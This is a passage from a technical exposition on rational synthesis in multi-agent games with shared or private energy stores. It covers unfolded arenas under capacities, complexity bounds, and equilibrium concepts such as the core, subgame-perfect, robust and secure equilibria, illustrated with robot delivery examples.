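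For the two robots, a weak bound changes which numbers of charges $k$ work. B is careful, the battery starts empty, and the hand-over uses 1 unit, so B can never receive more than the capacity minus 1.

| Capacity | Most that B can receive | Values of $k$ that work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | every $k\ge 2$ |
| 3 or more | 2 or more | only $k=2$ |

With capacity 1, B receives an empty battery at best and can't make A's delivery. With capacity 2, any charge after the second is wasted, so B receives 1 unit, which is enough for A's delivery but not for B's own. With capacity 3, the battery can store a third charge, which B can use for itself.

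Capacity 2 also makes A's software simpler. A no longer has to count, because charging until the battery is full and then handing over always leaves B with exactly 1 unit. A fuller battery at the start does no harm either. The game had no solution when a battery without a capacity started with 3 units, but a battery of capacity 2 starts with at most 2, and A can then hand over immediately. Under a strict bound of 2 instead of a capacity, A would have to stop charging in time, because the third charge would violate the bound.

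### Unfolding the arena

When every store has a capacity, only finitely many combinations of levels are possible. Condurache and colleagues use this to build the unfolding, a larger arena without costs.

1. For every state $s$ and every combination of levels with $0\le c_i\le B_i$, create a state $(s,c_1,\dots,c_d)$. It has the same owner and labels as $s$. The play starts at $(s_0,0,\dots,0)$.
2. Add one more state, $\bot$, for exhaustion. Its only edge leads back to itself.
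3. For every edge from $s$ to $t$ and every combination of levels, compute the new levels with the rule above. If they are all at least zero, draw an edge to $t$ with the new levels. If any of them is negative, draw the edge to $\bot$.
4. Add to the system objective the condition that the play never reaches $\bot$.

For the two robots with capacity 2, this gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 states, of which the play can reach seven.

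| State, level | Moves |
|---|---|
| *a*, 0 | charge to (*a*, 1), or hand over to $\bot$ |
| *a*, 1 | charge to (*a*, 2), or hand over to (*b*, 0) |
| *a*, 2 | charge and stay at (*a*, 2), or hand over to (*b*, 1) |
| *b*, 0 | either delivery leads to $\bot$ |
| *b*, 1 | A's delivery leads to (*done-A*, 0), B's own to $\bot$ |
| *done-A*, 0 | stay |
| $\bot$ | stay |

No path leads to *done-B*, so B can't win and has no profitable deviation. With capacity 3, the unfolding also has a path to (*b*, 2), from which B can make its own delivery. That state is in B's winning region, so the solution has to avoid it. The winning regions of the unfolding replace the credit thresholds used for an unlimited battery, and any algorithm for rational synthesis without resources works on the unfolding.

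### Goals that an agent can meet before the store runs out

In the 2022 construction, only the system objective excludes $\bot$, and each agent keeps its original objective. According to Proposition 6, the careful problem has a solution exactly when the unfolding has a Nash equilibrium that meets the extended system objective. Taken literally, this equivalence fails for agents that can reach their goal and then exhaust the store.

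For example, a robot with an empty battery can move to either *dock* or *window* without using energy. The robot wants to visit *window*, and the system objective is that it visits *dock*. Staying at *dock* forever uses no energy, but at *window* every further move uses 1 unit, and the robot can neither go back nor recharge. A careful robot has no reason to choose *window*, because its battery would run out on the next move, so going to *dock* is a solution. In the unfolding, however, the play through *window* to $\bot$ visits *window*. If the robot's objective is still $\Diamond\,\mathit{window}$, that play counts as a success, so the deviation is profitable and going to *dock* is no longer a solution.

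The problem also affects objectives that forbid an event. Nothing collides in $\bot$, so a robot with the objective $\Box\neg\mathit{collision}$ could prevent all future collisions by draining the battery.

The remedy is to add the same condition to every agent's objective:

$$\widehat{\mathsf{Obj}}_i=\mathsf{Obj}_i\wedge\Box\neg\bot .$$

A deviation then succeeds in the unfolding exactly when it meets $\mathsf{Obj}_i$ and exhausts no store, which is the definition of a careful agent's deviation. This condition may already be implicit in the paper, which evaluates a play in the unfolding by the corresponding play in the original arena, since a play that enters $\bot$ has no corresponding play. A programmer who implements the construction still has to write the condition out, but it adds only a few symbols to each formula, so the complexity result below still holds.

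The problem doesn't show up in the two-robot game, because B would reach its goal on the same move that exhausts the battery. The unfolding sends that move straight to $\bot$, so the play never visits *done-B*.

For careless agents, $\bot$ discards too much information, because they may still reach their goals after a store runs out. The unfolding must replace $\bot$ with a second copy of the arena, without levels, in which the play continues after a store runs out. The system objective then forbids entering this copy, while the agents' own objectives stay the same.

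### How hard the problem is with capacities

For LTL objectives, Condurache and colleagues prove that the cooperative problem with careful agents and limited stores is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same class as controller synthesis. The lower bound comes from controller synthesis itself. For the upper bound, write $|S|$ for the number of states in the original arena. The unfolding has

$$|S|\cdot\prod_{i=1}^{d}(B_i+1)+1$$

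states, which is exponential in the length of the description because the capacities are in binary. Kupferman and Shenwald showed that the running time of cooperative synthesis is polynomial in the size of the graph, singly exponential in the system objective and doubly exponential in the objectives of the other agents. A polynomial in an exponentially large number is still only exponential, so the formulas dominate the worst case.

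With capacities, doubly exponential time is enough for any number of stores, whereas a gap between the upper and lower bounds remains for a single unlimited battery. Non-cooperative synthesis for careful agents also becomes decidable, because existing algorithms apply to the unfolding. These algorithms would find no solution for the two robots with capacity 2, because B still has nothing to lose.

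"No harder than controller synthesis" describes the worst case over all formulas, though, and says little about the size of a particular job. Five stores of capacity 100 multiply the number of states by

$$101^5 = 10{,}510{,}100{,}501 .$$

The floor with two robots and ten cells would grow from 200 states to about 2.1 trillion. If the objectives are simple, this growth is the main source of complexity. For a fixed number of agents with reachability goals, cooperative synthesis takes polynomial time without resources but exponential time with the unfolding.

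Coarser units make the state space much smaller. If each store has only the levels 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, the factor drops to $11^5=161{,}051$, and the same floor has about 32 million states. If an engineer rounds every use of energy up and every gain down, the model never overestimates the energy left, so a play that is feasible in the model is feasible in reality. But the same rounding underestimates how much energy a loser has for an exit. An exit that the model rules out for lack of energy may be possible on the real robots, and the equilibrium would then fail. To be safe, the program has to track a low estimate of each store to check that the play is feasible and a high estimate to check whether a loser can exit, which makes the state space larger again.

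### A capacity that creates an equilibrium

Condurache and colleagues illustrate the effect of capacity with three agents and two stores. Agent 1 starts at state *a*, where it can pump any number of times. Each round of pumping adds 2 units to the first store and 1 to the second. Agent 1 can then pass the turn to agent 2 at *b*, who can end the run there or pass the turn to agent 3 at *c*. Agent 3 then chooses between two final states, the common goal and the private goal. The common goal satisfies agents 1 and 2 and the system objective, while the private goal satisfies agents 2 and 3. Ending the run at *b* satisfies only agent 2.

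Both stores start empty, and agent 1 has to pump at least three times, since the path to the common goal uses 3 units of the second store.

| Step | Change | Levels, unlimited | Levels, capacity 3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| three rounds of pumping at *a* | +2, +1 each | 6, 3 | 3, 3 |
| *a* to *b* | 0, −1 | 6, 2 | 3, 2 |
| *b* to *c* | −2, −1 | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |
| *c* to the common goal | −1, −1 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
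| or *c* to agent 3's private goal | −3, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, 1 |

With unlimited stores, agent 3 always arrives at *c* with at least 4 units in the first store and can afford its private goal, which costs 3. The common goal is therefore never the outcome of an equilibrium, and pumping more only makes agent 3 richer. With a capacity of 3, half of what agent 1 pumps into the first store overflows. Agent 3 arrives with 1 unit there, enough for the common goal but not for its own. It could pump at *c* to gain 1 unit in the first store, but each round of that uses 2 units of the second, which holds only 1. Agent 3 has no profitable deviation, agents 1 and 2 win, and the profile is a solution. (The paper prints the levels at *c* as 1 and 2, but its edge costs give 1 and 1. The verdict is the same.)

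These costs also leave only a narrow range of workable capacities. When the second store's capacity is fixed at 3, the first store works with a capacity of 3 or 4. With a capacity of 2, the first store is empty at *c* and no agent can reach the common goal. With a capacity of 5 or more, agent 3 arrives with at least 3 units and takes its private goal.

### Choosing a capacity

An engineer who can still choose the battery might treat its capacity as an unknown. *Limit Your Consumption! Finding Bounds in Average-energy Games* (2015) studies a version of this problem with one store and a hostile opponent, where the question is whether some finite capacity lets the controller keep the store's level between zero and that capacity. In that setting, if one capacity is sufficient, every larger one is too.

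This pattern does not always hold for careful agents. In the three-agent example, tests at capacities of 2 and 5 would both fail, and an engineer who concluded that nothing in between could work would miss both solutions. A very large capacity also cannot replace an unlimited store in general. If a program could compute, for every game, a capacity at which the limited and unlimited versions have the same answer, it could solve the unlimited problem by unfolding, but that problem is undecidable. Units added to a full store are also lost, which can make later counts wrong. With capacity 2, adding 1 unit three times and then removing 2 leaves the store empty, although an unlimited one would still hold 1 unit, so a simulated machine could pass a zero test that it should fail.

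Condurache and colleagues leave synthesis with unspecified capacities or edge costs to future work. The engineer choosing from a short list of batteries on the market can unfold the arena for each battery and solve each case separately.

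## What a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee

An engineer who recommends a Nash equilibrium wants to conclude that the agents will actually do what the profile prescribes. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The engineer knows each agent's goal.
2. Each agent knows the recommended profile and expects the others to follow it.
3. An agent departs from the profile only if it gains by doing so alone.
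4. The agents would carry out the punishments that the profile threatens.

If all four are true, the agents will follow the profile. In practice, any of them may be false.

### Knowing the goals

Suppose the engineer recommends that A charge twice, believing that B is careful and that B's own delivery uses 2 units. B then receives 1 unit. If B is careless, it makes its own delivery anyway and the battery level falls to −1. If B is careful but its delivery uses only 1 unit, B also makes its own delivery, without exhausting the battery. A's parcel stays behind in both cases.

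One defence of the premise is that agents' goals are easier to find out than their behaviour. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) points out that a detailed model of a human operator or a sophisticated robot may be hard to build, while its overarching goals are often clear. That is plausible for B's goal of delivering its own parcel, but the two-charge solution also depends on whether B aims to avoid an empty battery, which is much harder to observe from outside.

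An engineer who is unsure of an agent's goal can list several candidates and look for a profile that is an equilibrium under all of them. The other agents don't know which goal is real, so their punishment has to defeat every candidate goal that the recommended play leaves unmet. An engineer who is unsure whether an agent is careless can simply assume that it is, because every solution for careless agents also works for careful ones. But the two-robot game has no solution for a careless B, so under that assumption the engineer would have no profile to recommend.

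### Knowing which equilibrium

Even with the right goals, the agents may settle on a different equilibrium from the intended one. If A is also an independent agent, one equilibrium is for A to charge twice and B to make A's delivery. Another is for A to charge forever, because B would always make its own delivery.

Worse, the agents may each follow a different equilibrium. Brice describes a car park whose only entrance is too narrow for two cars to pass. A protocol could give priority to departing cars, with cars alternating when queues form on both sides. Priority for arriving cars would work just as well. But if a departing driver expects priority for departures and an arriving driver expects priority for arrivals, they meet in the entrance, because their strategies come from different equilibria and do not form an equilibrium together.

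The usual reply is that the engineer publishes the profile, as a standards body publishes a protocol. Fisman and colleagues, who made this comparison, also concede its limit: if another agent departs from its assigned strategy, a Nash equilibrium guarantees nothing. They offer dominant strategies as a more stable alternative. A strategy $\sigma_i$ is dominant if agent $i$ never does better with another strategy, whatever the others do:

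$$\mathsf{play}(\tau_{-i},\tau_i)\in\mathsf{Win}_i\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathsf{play}(\tau_{-i},\sigma_i)\in\mathsf{Win}_i\qquad\text{for all }\tau.$$

An agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to know what the others will do. For LTL goals, finding a solution in dominant strategies is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is finding one in Nash equilibrium, so the stronger concept doesn't raise the worst-case complexity class. But such solutions often don't exist. Charging twice is not dominant for A, because B might wait for exactly three charges before making A's delivery.

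The other reply is to require every equilibrium to be good, as non-cooperative synthesis does. The engineer then doesn't have to persuade anyone to choose a particular equilibrium. But this requirement rules out many useful designs. In the two-robot game it leaves no solution, because when B loses either way, it is indifferent between the two deliveries. The requirement doesn't help the drivers in the car park entrance either. Traffic flows under both priority rules, so every equilibrium may be good, but drivers block the entrance if some follow one rule and some follow the other.

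### Acting alone

A Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by a single agent, so agents may still be able to do better by changing their strategies together. Brice gives an example in which two people get the chance to sign a document, one after the other. Both earn money if both sign, and otherwise neither earns anything. If both plan never to sign, neither can gain by changing plans alone, so their plans form an equilibrium.

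A Nash equilibrium does not guarantee that agents can't gain by deviating together. This matters for machines because several of them may have one owner. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) mentions a person who uses a laptop and a phone on the same network. The devices are two agents in the protocol, but they can coordinate.

Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, study the core, a concept from the theory of games in which agents can make binding agreements. Let $C$ be a group of agents that all lose under the profile $\sigma$. The group has a beneficial deviation if it has a joint strategy $\sigma'_C$ with which

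$$\text{every member of } C \text{ wins, for all strategies } \sigma'_{-C} \text{ of the other agents.}$$

The core is the set of profiles from which no group has a beneficial deviation. Never signing is not in the core, because Adélaïde and Barthélémy can both sign and both win.

For LTL goals the core is never empty. If a group of agents can guarantee all its members' goals whatever the other agents do, then at least one member achieves its goal in every profile in the core, though the rest may not. Suppose agent 1 chooses once between *up* and *down* and is content with either, agent 2 wants *up*, and agent 3 wants *down*. Agents 1 and 3 could guarantee both their goals by agreeing on *down*. Yet *up* is in the core, because agent 1 already achieves its goal and has no reason to join a deviation.

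A profile can be in the core without being a Nash equilibrium. In the two-robot game, one such profile has A charge three times and B make A's delivery. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because B holds 2 units and could make its own delivery instead. The profile is still in the core because a beneficial deviation by B would have to win against every strategy of A, including the one in which A never hands over the units. By the time B holds the 2 units, A can no longer refuse, but the definition of the core compares whole strategies from the start of the game. An engineer worried about groups should therefore require a profile to be both in the core and a Nash equilibrium.

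Gutierrez and colleagues themselves object that the definition lets the outsiders respond in ways they would never rationally choose. They also study a version in which a deviation only has to succeed against credible responses, meaning those that leave the outsiders no worse off than under the original profile. A would lose its delivery by refusing to hand over, so its refusal isn't credible. The complexity ranges from PSPACE to 3EXPTIME, which is one exponential above controller synthesis, depending on the version and the question. *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games (Full Version)* (2023) gives tight bounds for agents that maximise a long-run average payoff, with the system objective in LTL or GR(1).

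So far every deviating agent has wanted to win. An agent might also harm others when doing so does not worsen its own outcome. In Brice's strong secure equilibria, no group can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members, which rules out this kind of spite.

His main application is the exchange of goods online. Adélaïde, Barthélémy and Capucine each have an endless supply of items for the other two, and nobody wants to send items without getting any back. With only two people, whoever receives first can cheat, and the usual solution is a third party that both trust. With three, each can act as intermediary for the other two. If Capucine helps Adélaïde cheat Barthélémy, he stops trading with both of them. Adélaïde keeps her gain, but Capucine loses a trading partner and gets nothing in return. Cheating as a pair harms one of the pair, so a rational Capucine won't join.

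This framework can model both untrusted and fully trusted agents. The engineer models a completely untrusted agent by giving it a goal that it always meets, so that no punishment can make it worse off. A fully trusted agent gets a goal that fails whenever any other agent's goal fails, so it never belongs to a harmful group. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) stresses that the engineer doesn't have to specify an attacker in advance, since any group of participants may be one.

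Strong secure equilibrium also has a gap, because it does not rule out profitable deviations. If Adélaïde and Barthélémy both plan never to sign, the profile is a strong secure equilibrium, since no group can harm an outsider by deviating. Brice applies the concept to protocols in which every agent wins, so nobody can gain by deviating and only harm has to be excluded. When some agents lose, as in most of the examples with a shared battery, the engineer has to check for profitable deviations separately.

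| Concept | Who deviates | Deviation it excludes | What the other agents do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | one agent | the agent turns a loss into a win | keep their strategies |
| Strong Nash equilibrium | a group | every member turns a loss into a win | keep their strategies |
| Core | a group | every member turns a loss into a win | anything |
| Strong secure equilibrium | a group | an outsider suffers and no member does | keep their strategies |

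Brice adapts a two-player game from Brenguier to decide whether a strong secure equilibrium with given payoffs exists. Prover proposes each move, and Challenger either accepts it or makes a different one. Whenever Challenger makes a different move, the agent who controls the current state is added to a list of deviators. If the list stays empty, Prover wins when the play gives the promised payoffs and meets the system objective. If the list has any agents on it, Challenger wins when every listed agent gets at least what it was promised and some other agent gets less than promised. Prover has a winning strategy exactly when the equilibrium exists.

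### Carrying out threats

The algorithms for Nash equilibrium use threats of punishment to deter agents from deviating, but these threats may not be credible. In Brice's car park, suppose that if any car enters out of turn, all the other cars stop forever. No driver gains by jumping the queue, so the protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But the other drivers also want to reach their destinations, so once someone has jumped the queue, they would do better to drive on than to stop. A threat to make the offender wait until the queue has cleared would be more credible, because the other drivers benefit from carrying it out.

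A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that occur only if someone deviates. Write $\mathsf{play}_h(\sigma)$ for the play that begins with the history $h$ and then follows $\sigma$. The condition is that, for every history $h$, every agent $i$ and every strategy $\tau$ of that agent,

$$\mathsf{play}_h(\sigma_{-i},\tau)\in\mathsf{Win}_i\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathsf{play}_h(\sigma)\in\mathsf{Win}_i .$$

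With $h$ set to the starting state, this is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The other histories test the threats.

If the courier is an independent agent, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the outcome that the engineer wanted from the courier and the sweeper. The courier's threat to stay in *hall* forever isn't credible. Whatever has happened before, a courier in *hall* can still meet its goal by going to *gate* again and again, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium it always leaves *hall* eventually. The sweeper can then sweep after every delivery, so both agents win and the dust never settles.

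If the engineer writes the courier's software, the threat is credible, and only the sweeper's choices have to be rational after every history. Whether a threat is credible therefore depends partly on who can reprogram the agent that makes it. A fixed program that the other owners can inspect is a real commitment, unlike one that its owner can change overnight.

Subgame perfection removes some bad equilibria as well as some useful ones. If Adélaïde has signed, Barthélémy gains by signing, so a plan never to sign is irrational at that point. Adélaïde can rely on this, so both sign in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. This argument works only because Barthélémy moves second. In an example from Gutierrez and colleagues, two agents simultaneously set one variable each to true or false in every round, and both want both variables to be true for ever. If both always choose false, neither can achieve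 this by deviating alone after any history, so the profile is subgame-perfect, even though it is not in the core.

In the two-robot game, the equilibrium in which A charges for ever is also subgame-perfect. B plans to make its own delivery after any number of charges. This is its best choice after three or more charges, and after fewer it loses whatever it does, so the plan is never irrational. The plan becomes irrational if both robots rank exhaustion last, because B then prefers to make A's delivery after two charges. A can count on this, and no other number of charges gets A's parcel delivered without exhausting the battery, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the outcome the engineer wants. Neither the new ranking nor subgame perfection is enough by itself when A is independent. With only the new ranking, charging for ever is still a Nash equilibrium, because B never has to carry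 out its plan.

The table compares how hard it is to find a Nash equilibrium and a subgame-perfect equilibrium with required winners or minimum payoffs. The entries for subgame-perfect equilibria come from Brice for parity objectives, Alluwaym and colleagues for reachability and safety, Fisman and colleagues for LTL, and Bruyère and colleagues for agents that rank a fixed number of payoffs.

| Objectives | Nash equilibrium | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |
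|---|---|---|
| Parity | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Reachability, safety | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of ranked payoffs | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Reachability is harder than parity here because the rest of a reachability game after a history depends on which agents have already reached their targets, and with $n$ agents there are up to $2^n$ possibilities. For parity objectives, the past makes no difference. When the agents share stores of limited capacity, the states of the unfolding already include the stores' levels, so the same algorithms apply to it. In Brice's energy games, the problem is undecidable for subgame-perfect equilibria too.

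### When an agent breaks down

A broken robot does not weigh gains and losses, so it may deviate even when it gains nothing. Punishing it does not help and can make the fault worse. Brenguier notes that agents may punish a deviator without regard for the payoffs of the rest, so that one faulty device blocks the whole protocol. The courier's threat has this defect, because deliveries stop for good if the sweeper goes to *bay* once after a sensor error.

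This defect is easy to repair. The courier can tolerate the sweeper's first hundred visits to *bay* and stop delivering only after the next one. The sweeper's objective is to sweep infinitely often, so a hundred visits don't help it meet that objective, and the profile is still an equilibrium. If the sweeper strays no more than a hundred times, deliveries continue and the disruption eventually ends. Long-run objectives allow this tolerance, but it doesn't help if the sweeper's fault is permanent.

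Brenguier studies a more general form of fault tolerance, in games where each agent wants to maximise a long-run average payoff. A profile is $k$-resilient if no group of $k$ agents can raise the payoff of any of its members by deviating. With $k=1$ this is Nash equilibrium. A profile is $(t,r)$-immune if, whatever any group $C$ of $t$ agents does, nobody outside the group loses more than $r$:

$$\mathsf{payoff}_i(\sigma_{-C},\sigma'_C)\;\ge\;\mathsf{payoff}_i(\sigma)-r\qquad\text{for every } i\notin C.$$

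A $(k,t,r)$-robust equilibrium has both properties. Immunity does not depend on why the agents in $C$ deviate, so it covers faults, mistaken goals and malice.

Brenguier's example is a server that sends files to clients and keeps a table with room for two connections. The programmer has yet to decide whether a client in the first place may also take the second, and whether the server checks the second place in every round or only when the first is empty. If it checks the second place only when the first is empty, a client can reconnect as soon as it has received its file, take the first place again and keep the other client waiting. If the server checks both places in every round but lets one client occupy both, a client can overwrite the other client's connection. Neither design has even a 1-resilient equilibrium. Brenguier considers the remaining design, in which the server checks both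 places in every round and reserves the second for a different client, the most promising.

Deciding whether a robust equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete for deterministic strategies. The problem is undecidable if strategies may use both memory and randomness, even with three agents, $k=1$ and $t=0$.

Immunity is also hard to achieve. If $t$ covers every agent except agent 0 and $r=0$, agent 0 must do as well as promised whatever the others do, which is controller synthesis again. In the two-robot game, no profile in which A succeeds is immune to a fault in B, because B makes the last move. Full immunity is therefore too strong a requirement for most systems in which agents depend on one another.

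A compromise is to guarantee only what matters most. The engineer splits the specification into an objective $\varphi_0$, which should hold if the agents follow the profile, and a hard specification $\psi_0$, which must hold against every behaviour:

$$\sigma \text{ is a 0-fixed equilibrium},\quad \mathsf{play}(\sigma)\models\varphi_0,\quad \mathsf{play}(\sigma_0,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_k)\models\psi_0 \text{ for all } \tau_1,\dots,\tau_k .$$

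*Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) similarly divides the specifications for a single system in a hostile environment into hard ones, which the system must satisfy, and weighted soft ones, which it satisfies as far as possible. With equilibria, this division adds little work if $\psi_0$ is a safety objective. The program first computes the set of states from which agent 0 can keep the system safe whatever the others do. It then deletes agent 0's moves out of that set and searches for an equilibrium in the remaining game. The other agents have no moves out of the set, so any strategy that agent 0 can still choose is safe.

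For example, the engineer might require that a sweeper that stays in *store* never lock the courier out. The program deletes the courier's move to *shaft*, and the equilibrium between *hall* and *gate* remains.

Suppose the hard specification for the two robots is that the battery never runs out, even if B misbehaves. B's own delivery uses 2 units, so A must charge at least three times before it hands over. But a careful B makes A's delivery only if A charges exactly twice. The extra charging that protects the battery if B is faulty would give a healthy B an incentive to deviate, so no strategy for A satisfies both requirements. The engineer would have to change the game, for instance by adding a cut-out that blocks any move the battery can't supply.

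### Passing because no response is rational

Requiring every equilibrium to be good still allows a loophole, which Brice calls the temptation of chaos. A strategy for agent 0 meets this requirement if it leaves the other agents with no equilibrium.

Ordinary synthesis has a similar problem. A specification often has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes that a system can satisfy such a specification by forcing the environment to violate the assumptions, and compares this to a football coach who fulfils a contract by injuring a player instead of winning the match. The paper therefore argues that, as well as being correct, the system should allow or help the environment to meet its assumptions where possible.

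For chaos to be a real danger, there must be games without equilibria. Bruyère and colleagues describe one in which subgame-perfect equilibria don't exist. Two agents take turns, and each can either end the run or pass. We can represent their preferences with these payoffs:

| | First agent ends the run | Second agent ends the run | Nobody ever ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's payoff | 1 | 2 | 0 |
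| Second agent's payoff | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose there were a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The first agent can always get 1 by ending the run, so the run must end after every history. The second agent can also get at least 1 whenever it has the turn, so from there the second agent must be the one who ends the run. The first agent therefore gets 2 by passing, and always passes. But then the second agent can also pass forever and get 2 instead of 1, which contradicts the assumption.

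Brice's example adds an agent 0 to a game that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Agent 0 controls no state and gets 0 on every play. Under the definition, its strategy still guarantees a payoff greater than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, because there are none.

His repair uses $\varepsilon$-subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, after any history. The engineer finds the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which such an equilibrium exists and requires the specification to hold in every equilibrium for that $\varepsilon$. In the game above, if each agent ends the run whenever it has the turn, the first agent could gain 1 by passing and the second could gain nothing, so these strategies form an equilibrium for $\varepsilon = 1$. No smaller value works, because all the payoffs are whole numbers. An $\varepsilon$ below 1 would therefore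 allow no gain at all, and this game has no exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. Agent 0 gets 0 in every equilibrium for $\varepsilon = 1$, and its strategy now correctly fails the test.

Brice proves that a smallest $\varepsilon$ always exists when agents maximise long-run averages. Checking a given finite-memory strategy in this way is complete for $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can query an NP solver. The original test was coNP-complete, so the repair adds relatively little complexity.

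Most of the turn-based games in the earlier sections need no repair, because a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists when agents either win or lose. That theorem doesn't cover agents with three payoffs, such as robots that rank exhaustion last, so an engineer who adopts that ranking should also check that an equilibrium exists.

With finer payoffs and unlimited memory, agent 0 can deliberately prevent an equilibrium. In another of Brice's examples, agent 0 rewards the other agent for leaving a state, and the reward grows with each round the other agent waits before leaving. Waiting one more round always earns more, but never leaving earns nothing, so the other agent has no best response. Since no equilibrium exists to violate a specification, every specification passes, even one that no play could satisfy.

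## Changing budgets, transfers and incentives

Sometimes the search finds no acceptable equilibrium. For example, if the two robots share a battery that has no capacity limit and starts with 3 units, B always has enough energy for its own delivery, so A's parcel stays behind. The engineer then has to change the game, perhaps by moving energy between the agents, paying or taxing them, or changing which agent moves next.

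### A battery for each agent

Suppose each robot has its own battery, so A's energy use no longer reduces B's budget and B can't use energy that A has charged. A's battery starts with 2 units and B's with 1, which keeps the total at 3, and neither robot can make a move that needs more energy than its own battery holds. A uses 1 unit to hand over the parcel. B has enough energy for A's delivery but not for its own, so the parcel arrives. A's last unit stays in its battery, where B can't use it.

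*Endogenous Energy Reactive Modules Games* (Gutierrez, Hyland and colleagues, 2024) studies games with private budgets of this kind, called Energy Reactive Modules Games. Agent $i$ has an energy level $E_i$ and a capacity $e_i^{\max}$, and it loses any energy it gains beyond that capacity. It can't choose a move that uses more energy than it has.

The agents move simultaneously, and each has an LTL goal that doesn't mention energy. Since no agent can overdraw its battery, careless and careful agents do not differ. Every agent can also do nothing at any time, so B could leave A's parcel where it is and wait, because B loses either way. Delivering the parcel would then be only one of several equilibrium outcomes.

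In one example, two robots start in the middle of three locations. Robot 1 has to service the left location and robot 2 the right one, but each job needs both robots present, and a robot can move only when both are in the same place. Robot 1 uses 1 unit to go either way. Robot 2 uses 1 unit to go left and 2 to go right. Both recover the units they used when they return to the middle after a job. If robot 1 starts with 1 unit and robot 2 with 2, they can go left together, return, and go right together. Both meet their goals, so this is an equilibrium. With only 1 unit, robot 2 could still help robot 1 but could never reach the right location. It is also an equilibrium for both robots to stay in the middle forever, because if one leaves alone, neither can move again, although this equilibrium isn't in the core.

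Checking whether a profile is an equilibrium is PSPACE-complete in these games. Deciding whether some or every equilibrium satisfies an LTL property is 2EXPTIME-complete. Both problems are in the same complexity classes without energy, because a polynomial-time translation turns the game into one without budgets. The capacities are essential, since Brice and colleagues proved that similar questions are undecidable when private budgets are unlimited.

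### Offers before the game

With private budgets, someone has to decide who starts with how much. The same paper lets the agents settle this themselves, in a two-stage game. Each agent $i$ begins by offering $\omega_i(j)$ units to every other agent $j$. It can't offer more than it has in total, or more than a recipient's battery can hold. The transfers change agent $i$'s initial level to

$$\min\Bigl(E_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\omega_i(j)+\sum_{j\neq i}\omega_j(i),\; e_i^{\max}\Bigr),$$

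and the agents then play the game from these levels.

If A started with all 3 units and B with none, A would offer B exactly 1, because B couldn't deliver anything with less and would make its own delivery with more.

These offers are unconditional. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie let players promise payments that depend on what the recipient does, and found that even binding promises don't always lead to an efficient outcome. Energy can't be paid this way, because B needs the unit before it can deliver anything. The transfer also changes B's options but not its preferences.

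An agent can't be sure which outcome will follow a set of offers. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore assume that each agent sorts the possible offer profiles into three grades by looking at the stable outcomes of the second stage:

- in the best grade, stable outcomes exist and all of them meet the agent's goal;
- in the middle grade, some of them meet it and others don't;
- in the worst grade, none of them meets it.

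An offer profile is Nash-stable if no agent can reach a better grade by changing its own offer alone. It is core-stable if, whenever a group of agents changes its offers, the other agents can change theirs so that at least one member of the group is no better off. The second-stage outcomes can also be either Nash equilibria or members of the core, which gives four combinations.

A larger version of the service example is meant to show that the choice matters. Robots 1 and 2 now start with empty batteries, and neither wants to stay in the same place for two steps in a row. Robots 3 and 4 can't move, but they hold 2 units and 1 unit respectively. Robot 3 wants the first two robots to go left together on their first move. Robot 4 wants them to go right together or to separate.

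Suppose robot 1 receives 1 unit. If robot 2 receives nothing, the pair can separate but can't travel together. If it receives 1 unit, they can travel together only to the left, and if it receives 2, they can go either way. Robot 3 prefers robot 2 to have exactly 1 unit, while robot 4 prefers it to have 0 or 2. Each of them can change robot 2's total by one unit, so one of them can always do better by changing its offer, and no offer profile is Nash-stable.

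A core-stable profile does exist. Robot 3 gives 1 unit each to robots 1 and 2, and robot 4 gives its unit to robot 2. If robot 3 withdraws its unit from robot 2, robot 4 can withdraw its own too. Robot 2 then has no energy, and robot 3 is worse off than before.

This argument assumes that robot 2 will go left with robot 1 even when robot 2 has only 1 unit, which the paper's definitions don't guarantee. Robot 2 can't meet its own goal with 1 unit, so it gains nothing by helping, and the outcome in which everyone stands still is also in the core. Robot 3 then gets the middle grade whether robot 2 has 1 unit or 2, and the core-stable profile is also Nash-stable. The example works as intended if robot 2 prefers to help whenever it can't win.

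For all four combinations, deciding whether a stable offer profile exists is 2EXPTIME-complete. There are at most exponentially many profiles to try, which adds little to the doubly exponential time needed to analyse each one. A stable offer profile may still be bad for the engineer. Gutierrez and colleagues mention malicious agents that pool their energy to bring about an undesirable outcome, and leave that problem open.

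### Redistribution by a central authority

An engineer who controls the agents' batteries can redistribute energy without the agents having to negotiate. Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge (2015) study this case in *Electric Boolean games*. In a Boolean game, each agent controls some true-or-false variables and wants a certain formula to be true. In an electric Boolean game, setting a variable also uses energy from the agent's battery. The designer may move energy between the agents before the game but can't add any.

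In the paper's three-agent example, each agent has one switch, and turning it off uses 2 units. Each agent starts with 1 unit, so all the switches stay on and everyone loses. If the designer gives all 3 units to the first agent, then in the only equilibrium it turns its switch off and the first two agents win. All three would win if every switch were off, but that takes 6 units, so no redistribution can achieve it.

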